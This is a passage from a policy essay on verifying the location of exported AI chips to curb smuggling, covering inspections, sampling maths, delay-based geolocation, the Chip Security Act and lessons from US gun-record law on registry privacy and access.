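| Site inspection | High | Inspectors and travel | Staged equipment |
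| Video inspection | Medium | Cameras and secure links | Synthetic video |
| Random return request | High | Storage and trained staff at embassies | Swapped serial numbers |
| Delay-based location check | High | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | Chips that are not yet running |

A "high" rating means even a well-funded buyer with state backing would find the check hard to evade. A "low" rating means a company with moderate resources could evade the check on its own. Avellar and Grunewald say they rated the checks by judgement, not by testing them.

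In document tracing, an auditor picks chips at random and checks the paperwork for each. She compares the export licence, invoice, purchase order and buyer's statement of use with one another, then with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receipts. A shipment of 500 servers with a receipt for 420 would need an explanation. But smugglers forge documents, and the auditor may have no right to see a foreign reseller's files. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect the method mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

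An accurate address is also of limited use if the named holder is a front for someone else. In high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to identify a buyer's ultimate owners, directors and main shareholders, and to screen them against government lists of restricted parties. They rate this as moderately effective. These checks can stop a bad sale but cannot show where the chips went afterwards.

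### Inspecting the building

Before a site inspection, the data centre sends the inspector a list of its chips' serial numbers, the chips' arrival records and a map of its racks. The inspector then finds a random sample of the chips, compares their numbers with the list, and photographs them.

American rules do not generally require foreign data centres to keep such a list. The exception is data centres pre-approved as Data Center Validated End Users. They must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, and BIS could extend that duty to other buyers. Without a list, an inspector can still notice a gross mismatch, such as a building too small for the 10,000 chips its owner bought.

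Staged inspections are the obvious danger after the Super Micro case, with its alleged dummy servers and its impostor from a law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet against names the company gave in advance, look for damage to the labels, and make sure the equipment works. They suggest screening the chips by serial number, then confirming the result by requesting a cryptographic signature from a running chip. Their "high" rating makes sense if inspectors take that last step, but it is generous if they rely on the labels.

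Video costs less. Fixed cameras could film the racks, or an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. The main threat is AI software that generates fake video in real time. Auditors can make this harder by asking for unscripted actions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack, and by using cameras that digitally sign their footage.

In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake if they confirmed that every registered chip was in place but never asked whether a company had unregistered chips.

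### How many chips should an inspector check?

If a share *m* of the chips on a list is missing, and an inspector looks for *n* of them at random, the chance that she discovers at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*.

Suppose 5 per cent of the chips are missing and the inspector checks 60 at random. The chance that all 60 are present is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent, so she finds at least one missing about 95 per cent of the time. Sixty checks work almost as well for 100,000 chips as for 5,000, which makes sampling practical at the largest data centres.

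If swapped labels hide nine in ten of the missing chips, an inspector can detect only 0.5 per cent of the chips as missing, and her chance of finding a missing chip in a sample of 60 falls to 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26 per cent. To get back to 95 per cent, she would need to check about 600 chips. She could instead have each of the original 60 chips produce a cryptographic signature, which a dummy with a copied sticker cannot do.

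She must also choose the chips independently. Checking all eight chips in each of eight servers gives her 64 serial numbers, but smugglers tend to take whole servers, so she has in effect made only eight checks. If 5 per cent of the servers are gone, her chance of finding a gap is 34 per cent.

Checking a random sample of chips is a very good way to find large diversions. In its first audit of Megaspeed, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of 136,000 chips, or 37 per cent. With an agreed list of serial numbers, an inspector who asked to see ten random chips would have had a 99 per cent chance of discovering a gap of that size. But a substantial loss can still go undetected. If all 60 chips in a sample are present, the inspector can be about 95 per cent confident that less than 5 per cent are missing. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 5 per cent would be 5,000 chips, worth about $170 million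 at Megaspeed's reported price per chip.

### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also require owners to send chips in for inspection. Under a random return request, BIS would pick serial numbers from its registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine each chip and return it. Most owners who had moved a chip to another country would be unable to bring it back in time.

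The arithmetic is the same as for inspections. If BIS asked a company to account for five randomly chosen chips a month, it would check 60 in a year. If 5 per cent of the company's chips were missing, BIS would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them.

Owners could probably cope with giving up the chips that BIS requests. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald followed 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. Data centres therefore already have a routine for swapping chips, and BIS could lend a replacement while it held the original. BIS could also compare owners' excuses with that failure rate. If an owner said that 5 per cent of the requested chips had broken down that year, that would be about eleven times the rate in the study.

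Embassies would carry a heavier burden, since they would need secure storage, a procedure for receiving chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each, and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The method is untried in export control, so its "high" rating is a forecast. The method also cannot work without a registry, because BIS cannot ask for a chip whose number and owner it does not know.

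### Measuring distance with a signal

A delay-based location check uses the time a message takes to reach a chip and return. A server at a known place, called a landmark, asks the chip for attestation and times the reply. No signal can outrun light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the chip's answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second by radio or through hollow fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume one of these links and set the limit at 1,500 km.

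Whether that is good enough depends on how far the landmark is from China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is roughly 2,000 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore rules out China. The southern tip of Yunnan is only about 830 km from Bangkok, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark there doesn't rule out China. The verifier would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds assuming ordinary fibre, or 5.5 on the cautious assumption.

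A smuggler can easily delay the chip's answer, for example by sending it on a detour. The delay can only make the chip look farther away, so it can hide the chip's location but cannot fake an approved one. The rules would therefore have to treat repeated slow answers as a failed check. Forwarding the message from an approved building to a chip in China does not help the smuggler, because the message still has to travel the longer distance.

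Private cables are a better way to cheat. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes and gets delayed by congestion, so a verifier has to allow honest owners some extra time. Suppose the verifier accepts a response time of 20 milliseconds because chips in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 km from Singapore, often take that long. A chip in Hainan with a direct line could respond just as quickly. An attacker could also take over a landmark and falsify its clock, or steal a chip's key and respond from a computer nearby. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry of where each chip should be.

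The landmark network would cost only $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year to run if it served a million chips. But chips in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to the check, so it cannot detect diversion on the way to the data centre until the chips fail to appear there.

Nvidia has begun to use the idea. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software combines signal delays with data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more GPUs than the software covers. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds;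 Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

An error of 32 km is usually small enough to identify the country but too large to identify the building. The software also cannot locate chips whose owners never install it. Nvidia would learn most from the software by comparing the chips it locates with a list of all the chips sold to each customer, then asking about the rest.

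### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these checks. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 with bipartisan support. The original version, reproduced by Congress.wiki, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export. An August 2025 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline to a year.

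The bill also became more flexible about the method. It began as a requirement for location technology, but a July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable "chip security mechanisms", including manual checks. Commerce could choose periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, delay-based location checks, or another mechanism. It could also accept periodic certificates from a company headquartered in the United States that kept secure control of its own chips.

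The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether an exported chip has reached a forbidden destination. By the same deadline, it would have to issue a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to provide this verification or when there is evidence of tampering. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then require them within another two years.

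Rehman points out that the committee's version allows but does not require Commerce to record where each exported chip is and who uses it. That optional record is the closest thing in the bill to a chip registry. Without it, Commerce could require thousands of separate checks and have no single list to compare them with.

The bill's sponsors then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered an amendment that would start the assessment of mechanisms on the day of enactment and cover chips that someone had illegally "diverted or accessed". The word "accessed" appears to extend it to remote use. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the Act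 and two other chip measures. Chow (2026) reported that Beijing objected to the measures as a threat to global supply chains.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, quoting Politico). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures in the defense bill, but as of 4 December they had not released the final text, and the Act was not yet law. If it passes this month with the committee's timetable, the basic checks could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030.

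### The dispute over the Act

Security groups worry that attackers could exploit a feature for locating chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that the required feature could compromise systems that depend on the chips, including those of American allies. In August 2025, Nvidia objected more broadly to proposals for remote "kill switches", saying that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)).

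The second objection does not fit the Act very well. The provisions that Rehman quotes deal with detecting and reporting diversion, and none would let anyone switch off a chip. A location check needs only a signed answer to a random number, and Nvidia's recent chips can already provide one. The first objection is stronger, because any new code that accepts outside messages can contain mistakes, and every chip would have the same ones. Commerce could reduce this risk by publishing the design for outside experts to test, or avoid it by choosing audits instead. The assessment of stronger mechanisms could revive the second objection if Commerce considered features that do more than report a location.

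Chip makers also object to the cost and the haste. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, called the features "complex, costly, and unproven" and warned that they could damage foreign customers' trust, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The same article reports that a group of companies wrote in support of the bill. One of them, GeoComply, sells location verification, so it has a commercial interest in the bill.

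Recent evidence weakens the claim that the technology is unproven. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites a demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own version. In November 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements were technically feasible (Newsroom America). A demonstration does not prove that the checks would work against a determined smuggler with a private cable. Still, it is hard for the industry to argue that a year is too short to introduce checks that Nvidia, its largest member, has already built.

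Foreign customers' trust is harder to assess. Some buyers may dislike a chip that reports its location to an American company, and may switch to Chinese suppliers if their chips become good enough. But given the prices that smugglers' customers pay, demand for Nvidia's chips seems unlikely to collapse over a location check.

Supporters of the bill say the alternative is to let smuggling continue. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that favours tougher policy on China, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that every exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what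 country it goes to". Delay-based checks are accurate enough to show which country a chip is in, but not to support a registry of which building it is in.

Rehman, by contrast, criticises the bill as too slow and too weak, while admitting to having no legal background. The bill calls for "periodic" audits. Commerce could announce these in advance, giving a company time to fill its racks with borrowed or dummy equipment. Checking a random sample of serial numbers offers little protection if the company has staged the whole room. Commerce could fix this without new legislation by requiring short-notice inspections, which the word "periodic" does not forbid.

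### Who would do the checking?

BIS has too little money and outdated technology for the job, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but they think that would not be enough even if Congress approved it. The front customer in the Super Micro case bought servers worth more than five times that amount in two years, and chips are only one of the goods that BIS controls.

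Staff are the scarcest resource, and BIS would need the fewest if automatic checks covered every chip and people visited only where something looked wrong. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where companies would file their documents and software would look for missing or inconsistent entries. They also suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, whom exporters would pay. No such system exists yet. The allegation that a Super Micro manager arranged a "friendly" auditor is a good reason for BIS to assign the auditors itself, even if the companies pay them. BIS should also visit some sites with clean records at random, because otherwise it could not learn what the automatic checks miss.

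A registry would make it easier to hold sellers responsible after a resale, because their liability depends on what they knew. Huang said in his prepared statement to the Senate that Nvidia did not knowingly sell to companies that diverted chips (CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026)). Such a claim is hard for prosecutors to disprove when no one tracks the chips. If a registry showed that a customer had failed to produce 5 per cent of the chips in its last order, a seller who shipped the next order could hardly claim ignorance. A duty to report transfers would also create a simpler offence, since BIS would need to prove only that a company had sold a chip without reporting it.

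Foreign resellers would be the hardest companies to hold to a reporting rule. BIS can impose civil penalties on them without another government's help, but a small trading company can ignore a fine, close, and reopen under another name. BIS's strongest leverage is therefore its control over the next shipment. It could make reporting a condition of every export licence and require each buyer to pass it on to its own customers, much as Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence a requirement for neoclouds. This would work on companies that expect to buy more chips, but it would have little effect on a reseller that plans to sell one large order to China and disappear, so BIS would need to check new customers before their first large shipment.

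## Who may read the records?

Very few people may use a gun's serial number to find the buyer, although anyone who picks up the gun can read the number. Dealers keep most sales records on their own premises, and Congress has restricted what ATF may do with the records it receives. A chip registry would also need access rules, since a list of who holds AI chips and where would interest competitors, thieves and spies as well as inspectors.

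### The ban on a gun registry

The main restriction comes from the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986, which amended section 926(a) of the Gun Control Act. The amendment, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements*, bars any new rule that requires dealers to send their sales records, or any part of the contents, to a facility that the federal government or a state owns, manages or controls, or to record them there. It also bars any new rule that establishes "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions".

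The ban limits only the rules ATF can make. The same section leaves unchanged the government's authority to ask, during a criminal investigation, where a gun went, as NRA-ILA (2022), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, acknowledges. In section 923(g)(4), Congress itself required closed dealers to send ATF their files, so ATF's archive of those files does not depend on a new rule.

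Congress has also restricted ATF through the agency's budget. Every year from fiscal 1979 to fiscal 2011, it barred ATF from spending money on "consolidating or centralizing" the sales records that dealers keep, and in fiscal 2012 it made the limit permanent, according to ATF. *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete* (Schlangen, 2026) describes another permanent limit, which forbids ATF to retrieve closed dealers' records electronically "by name or any personal identification code".

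ATF staff can search the archive by a gun's serial number but not by a buyer's name. For example, they can use a pistol's serial number to find out that Jane Smith bought it, but they cannot search for her name to find her other guns.

In 2003 Congress also closed public access to ATF's database of completed traces, which links crime guns to the shops that sold them. The Washington Post, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2010), reported that this "blackout" helped cut off a growing number of lawsuits against gun shops and newspaper investigations of them. To study shops around Washington, the Post had to analyse state and local records instead. ATF still publishes national and state totals, but these don't show which shop sold the guns.

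### The register that does exist

For machine guns and the other weapons covered by the 1934 Act, the federal government does keep a central register, the National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record. It lists weapons held by private owners and by state and local police, but not those held by the federal government. Congress barred civilians from acquiring machine guns made after 19 May 1986, the day it enacted the registry ban, so new production can no longer add machine guns to the civilian part of the register.

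Congress has thus accepted a register for a small class of weapons it considers especially dangerous but forbidden one for ordinary guns. A register also needs enforcement to stay accurate, because owners who face little risk of prosecution have less reason to report what they buy. Williams (2026) reports in *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles* that in October 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop broadly enforcing registration of silencers, short-barrelled rifles, short-barrelled shotguns and certain other guns. The register will therefore gradually stop matching what people own.

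### Confiscation, tracing and secrecy

Gun owners' groups mainly fear that a future government will use sales records to take guns away. The best example in Pratt (2026), *Written Testimony*, submitted to a Senate committee on behalf of Gun Owners of America, is New York City. Officials there began registering rifles and shotguns in the mid-1960s and promised never to use the lists to disarm honest citizens. In 1991 the city banned many of the same guns, and the next year police raided a Staten Island man who had refused to comply.

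The newspaper passage that Pratt quotes does not explain how the police found the man, so it is weak evidence that the register led them to him. But the example shows that a promise about records can outlast the officials who made it, and even the law that made the guns legal. Pratt also lists countries where genocide followed gun registration, but that list proves much less, because many governments have registered guns without confiscating them or killing their owners.

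Pratt also warns that a breach of ATF's archive would expose the names, addresses and guns of more than 100 million people. The exact number is doubtful, since ATF counts images and one buyer may appear in many of them, but burglars would value such a list. Pratt doesn't want ATF to keep the records at all, and he supports a bill, the No REGISTRY Rights Act, that would require ATF to destroy the existing archive.

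In May 2026, ATF proposed destroying older records. It estimates that about 500 million of its 1.3 billion images are more than 20 years old, so even the shorter proposed limit, 20 years, would leave about 800 million. ATF says the proposal is partly meant to ease fears of a registry. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) replies that those fears are baseless and quotes ATF's director, Robert Cekada, telling the Senate that the records "are not organized as a comprehensive registry". It adds that a later government could reverse the rule but could not recreate the records.

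Police have the most to lose from deletion, and Everytown complains that ATF apparently did not consult the state, local and foreign forces that use its tracing service. According to an internal email that Everytown cites, ATF already gave up another source of information in May 2025, when it indefinitely suspended the programme under which dealers with many recent crime-gun traces reported the used guns they acquired.

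Neither side can show how many crimes the records help to solve. Pratt quotes an ATF admission that its tracing centre cannot link traces to successful prosecutions. He treats this as a reason to delete the records, but it is equally a reason to let researchers study them. A researcher with access to individual traces could follow a sample through the courts and find out how often the first buyer's name helped the case. The 2003 limit protects the privacy of buyers and the reputations of shops, but it also makes it difficult to gather this evidence, which might settle the argument.

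### Could AI turn the archive into a registry?

Schlangen, a law student writing for the University of Wyoming's Firearms Research Center, argues that the ban may no longer achieve its purpose. In November 2021, ATF had about 921 million records from closed dealers and had digitised 94 per cent of them. Many are images of the form a buyer fills in, which shows the buyer's name, address and date of birth and the gun's serial number.

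ATF says that Congress ordered it to hold these records, that it uses them for tracing, and that it does not retrieve them in a forbidden way. The visible safeguard is that staff cannot search the text. Steven Dettelbach, then the director, said in 2024 that ATF pays a contractor to remove the search function from its copy of Adobe Acrobat. Schlangen objects that current AI models can read a page from its image, so removing the search function does not stop them from extracting a name.

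He describes three abilities that would amount to a registry. Officials could enter a person's name and get a list of guns the person probably owns. They could also list the probable gun owners in a county, or enter a serial number and get a likely owner without the usual trace. A model might provide these abilities by extracting data from the forms and combining it with trace requests, multiple-sale reports and other federal data.

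Schlangen does not claim that ATF has done any of this. As evidence that it might, he cites a July 2025 speech in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted that AI models would ingest "all the government data". Kratsios did not mention ATF or guns, and the executive order that followed in November concerned scientific data.

The technical part of the argument is strong. Schlangen concedes that the job would need a great deal of computing power, but the cost is no longer much of a barrier. If reading each image cost a tenth of a cent, ATF's 1.3 billion images would cost $1.3 million, and at one cent they would cost $13 million. Accuracy is a bigger problem. If a model read the name, the address and the serial number correctly 99 per cent of the time each, it would make at least one mistake on about 3 per cent of forms, or 39 million out of 1.3 billion. The result would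 also be incomplete, because the archive omits dealers still in business and most private resales. It would be a poor guide to who owns a particular gun today, but good enough to show officials which addresses to visit.

The legal part is less certain. In *NRA v. Reno* (2000), a federal appeals court allowed the government to keep background-check records for six months for audits, because such a partial record was not a system of registration. ATF's archive, by contrast, covers decades. The court also deferred to the government's reading of the statute, a kind of deference the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Schlangen wants judges to ask whether a system can reliably provide any of the three abilities he identifies at scale, however it stores the data.

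That test has two weaknesses. The third ability closely resembles an ordinary trace, which Congress allows, so the test could make tracing illegal just because a computer made it faster. Section 926(a) also restricts new rules, and ATF might not need one to run a model on images it already has. The spending limit is a more direct obstacle because it forbids retrieval by name with any software. But a request for every buyer in one postcode does not begin with a name, and no court has decided whether the limit covers such a request.

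The lesson for chips is to decide at the start what a registry should leave out. No one can get an address from a registry that never collected it, but a ban on searching the records protects people only while officials obey it and the technology stays the same.

### Does the privacy argument apply to companies?

Most of the case against a gun registry is about citizens and their government, and much of it doesn't apply when the owner is a company with 10,000 chips. ATF already makes this distinction in a proposed rule designed partly to calm fears of a registry. The rule would destroy old records of sales to the public but permanently keep manufacturers' and importers' records of the guns they make or acquire. Those records cover dealings between businesses and, in ATF's words, "have no utility for determining which citizens own particular firearms".

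American law makes a similar distinction between people and companies elsewhere. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a corporation has no "personal privacy" under the part of the Freedom of Information Act that protects people named in law enforcement files. Companies can still protect trade secrets, but while a person may want to keep a gun purchase private for life, a company usually wants to hide a chip purchase only until its data centre opens or its rivals have caught up. A chip registry could therefore publish old entries after a few years with little harm to the buyers.

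A competitor could learn a lot from recent entries. Suppose they showed that a company had just received 10,000 H100s. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usually used for training. Running at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in total. From that figure, the competitor could estimate the largest model the company could train in a quarter. The address might also reveal a new data centre months before the company announced it.

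The fear of confiscation also applies to chips, but a data centre in Malaysia would be reporting to a foreign government, whereas an American gun owner can vote against his own. The United States could use the registry to decide whom to threaten with cutting off chip supplies, perhaps over a dispute unrelated to smuggling. If countries later agreed to limit AI development, they might also use it to choose which chips to switch off or remove. Supporters of such an agreement would regard that as the registry's purpose, but owners would be right to ask about it before registering.

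The danger of theft is almost the same for chips as for guns. Large clusters are hard to hide, so their addresses are often public already. But a warehouse holding a few hundred uninstalled chips is much less visible and a better target for thieves.

Keeping records secret can protect wrongdoing as well as legitimate business. The 2003 limit on disclosing trace data shielded gun shops from lawsuits and reporters, and a similar limit on chip records would shield server builders and distributors whose customers repeatedly lose chips. A regulator could avoid this by keeping current holdings confidential but publishing how many chips each seller's customers had failed to account for.

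Some owners will still be individuals, such as researchers and hobbyists who buy powerful graphics cards. Cloud companies also rent chips to individuals. The optional record in the original Chip Security Act included each chip's "current end-user". If that meant everyone who rented time on a chip, the registry would expose what thousands of people were working on, which is far more sensitive than the name of the company that owned the hardware.

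Owners' trust in whoever holds the records also affects what they report. When a dealer helps with a private sale, ATF proposes that the dealer keep the form for only 90 days, because people who feared a longer record might sell without a background check. Resellers who thought a chip registry would leak their customer lists to Nvidia or a rival would have a similar reason to avoid it.

### Who could read a chip registry?

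A registry could have several kinds of reader, each with access to different parts.

| Reader | What it could learn | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's maker | First buyers, and locations if customers run its software | It may overlook missing chips to protect sales, or study customers that compete with it |
| BIS | Holdings and addresses in many countries | Leaks, or pressure on foreign owners |
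| Accredited auditors | The contents and layout of the buildings they visit | Bribery, or the sale of one client's plans to another |
| Allied governments | Holdings on their own territory | Favours to local companies, or refusal to share |
| An international body | Each country's total, and perhaps each site | Espionage by member states |
| Buyers of used chips | Whether someone has reported a chip stolen | Criminals may use the service to test numbers |

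Leaving the records with the chipmaker would require the least new disclosure. Nvidia knows its direct customers, and its Fleet Intelligence software shows it where some of their chips are. But outsiders would then have to trust Nvidia, as they had to when it said it had accounted for Megaspeed's missing chips. Nvidia also earns money from the sales that an honest check might stop. Some of its largest customers, such as Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips and would not want Nvidia to track how they use every machine.

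BIS has the legal power that Nvidia lacks, and it could compare one maker's customers with another's. US law already requires the Commerce Department to keep export licence applications from the public unless it decides that disclosure is in the national interest. A registry would be a more valuable target than those applications because it would also record where the chips went afterwards. The original Chip Security Act directed Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" when it introduced the stronger security mechanisms, but that instruction does not specify who may see which records.

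Accredited auditors need access to only a few buildings at a time, not to the whole registry. An auditor who visits competing companies could still learn how each arranges its racks, cooling and network. BIS could bar auditors from advising chip owners for some years and rotate auditors between sites. Rotation would also make it harder to arrange a "friendly" audit like the one alleged in the Super Micro case.

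Allied governments can demand documents from resellers that BIS cannot reach. Taiwan, for example, used its own powers to prosecute a case over the B300 servers. These governments would need records of chips on their own territory and notice when a chip leaves for another country. They would not need a list of the chips that every American company holds in the United States, and a government that owned a cloud company could use such a list to see what its foreign rivals were building.

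An international body would be most useful under a treaty, when governments wanted to compare each other's total computing power. It would also carry the most serious risk of spying. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. China could reasonably fear the same from chip inspectors, and the United States could fear that Chinese members of the body would pass on the locations of its most important data centres.

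Buyers of used chips need to know only whether a chip is stolen. A service that tells them this could still help criminals if it confirmed which serial numbers were real, because smugglers could then print genuine numbers on dummy servers. The safest service would answer "no theft reported" both for a legitimate chip and for a number that never existed. It therefore could not warn a buyer about an invented number. To detect one, the buyer would have to switch the chip on and check its signed response.

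### Reactions abroad

China has treated American chip tracking as a security threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, China also objected to the chip measures in the US defence bill.

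The Chinese government has an obvious interest in keeping smuggled chips hidden, but part of its complaint would be fair even without smuggling. A Chinese company that bought H200s legally might have to let an American company confirm where its computers are. The US government would be very unlikely to accept the reverse arrangement for Chinese equipment in American data centres. Proof that the tracking code reports only a location might reassure some buyers, but the Chinese government could still object to disclosing it.

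Partner governments, by contrast, want control over what happens on their own territory. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit, with 30 days' notice, for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. This helps American enforcement, but it also gives Malaysia its own record of such movements and lets Malaysian officials decide who sees it. Malaysia's approach suggests a way to avoid the dispute over American surveillance that Convergence Analysis expected. Each government could collect reports locally and answer specific questions from the others. This arrangement would work badly where local officials were corrupt or wanted the chips to pass through.

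### Showing inspectors less

A registry can let an inspector check a company's claim without seeing all the records that support it. For example, a company with 100,000 chips could publish a fingerprint of its inventory list, made with the same hashing method that TSMC could use for its factory IDs. The inspector would then pick 60 entries at random, and the company would reveal only those, with proof that each was on the original list.

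An inspector who picked 60 entries would see only 0.06 per cent of the inventory, but she would be as likely to expose listed chips that are missing as if she had read the whole list before picking. The company must publish its list's fingerprint before she chooses, because otherwise it could write a list to fit her sample. She also has to know how many entries there are, so the method hides individual chips and their positions better than it hides the total. It cannot expose a chip that the company left off the list. She would need the makers' sales figures to do that.

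Customs officers could work with even less information. An officer in Singapore could scan a chip, ask whether its licence allows it to go to Thailand, and receive only a yes or a no, without seeing the chip's owner, price or previous address.

Users can learn more from such answers if they can ask many questions. If the system let them ask whether a chip was in any group of countries they chose, each answer could halve the possibilities. Eight questions would be enough to pick out one country from 200, since 2^8 is 256. The registry should therefore allow only a few fixed questions, limit how many each user can ask, and where possible require a signature from the chip to prove that the user has it.

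Thresholds would keep most individuals out of the registry. It could exempt consumer graphics cards and anyone with fewer than, say, 100 data-centre chips. Gun law already uses a threshold in its multiple-sale reports, which leave out anyone who buys a single handgun.

Smugglers would try to stay below the threshold. Hsu could avoid having his order of 2,400 chips reported by dividing it among 25 shell companies, each with no more than 99. Combining the counts of companies with the same owner would help, but only if officials could identify the owner. A better design would keep factory and first-sale records for every chip and apply the threshold only to the holder's name and address. An investigator who found one of the chips could then still ask the seller about it, much as ATF asks a gun dealer.

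Logging deters abuse by people who have permission to search. The system would record who made each query, when, and for which investigation, and an independent reviewer would look for officials who searched without a case. ATF has a modest version of this control. Every police force signs a written agreement before it uses the eTrace system, and Everytown says the agreement sets out the force's terms of use. The log needs protection too, since a smuggler who saw it would learn which companies were under investigation. The reviewer could publish the number of queries every year and keep the details secret until the cases had closed.

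Full addresses and building plans should go only to inspectors with security clearance, but governments may not trust each other's vetting. Malaysia may not trust an inspector cleared by the United States, and the United States may not trust one cleared by China. The International Atomic Energy Agency lets a country reject individual inspectors whom the agency proposes. A chip agreement could do the same, as long as it kept a country from rejecting one inspector after another until the chips had been moved. It might allow three refusals and then suspend new shipments to the site until an inspector had been inside.

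## What about guns and chips that never enter the system?

The Gun Control Act's marking rule did not cover guns that Americans already owned in 1968 or guns that people without a licence make for themselves. Most homemade guns have no serial number. ATF calls them privately made firearms, but they are better known as ghost guns.

Homemade guns have been a growing problem for police, though guns from before the 1968 Act are becoming less of a problem. By 2021 suspected homemade guns made up 3.4 per cent of the 564,229 trace requests that ATF processed, a slightly larger share than the older guns.

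### How many crime guns are homemade?

According to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, American police recovered 92,702 suspected privately made firearms between 2017 and 2023 and submitted them for tracing. Most have no serial number, so tracing one usually means recording that police found it. The shares below are accurate only if ATF's totals for all traced guns include privately made ones.

| Year | Homemade guns | All guns traced | Share |
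|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 337,903 | 0.5% |
| 2018 | 2,648 | 354,195 | 0.7% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 365,937 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 404,518 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 460,024 | 4.2% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 521,559 | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 515,121 | 5.3% |
| Total | 92,702 | 2,959,257 | 3.1% |

Published figures for the share of trace requests that involve privately made firearms (PMFs) differ mainly because writers divide by different totals. Dividing by every request ATF received in 2023, including those from foreign police, gives 4.2 per cent for that year. *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* (Weingarten 2025), published by a gun-rights group, gives 5.4 per cent for 2023 and 3.2 per cent over seven years, using a seven-year total 79,000 lower than ATF's.

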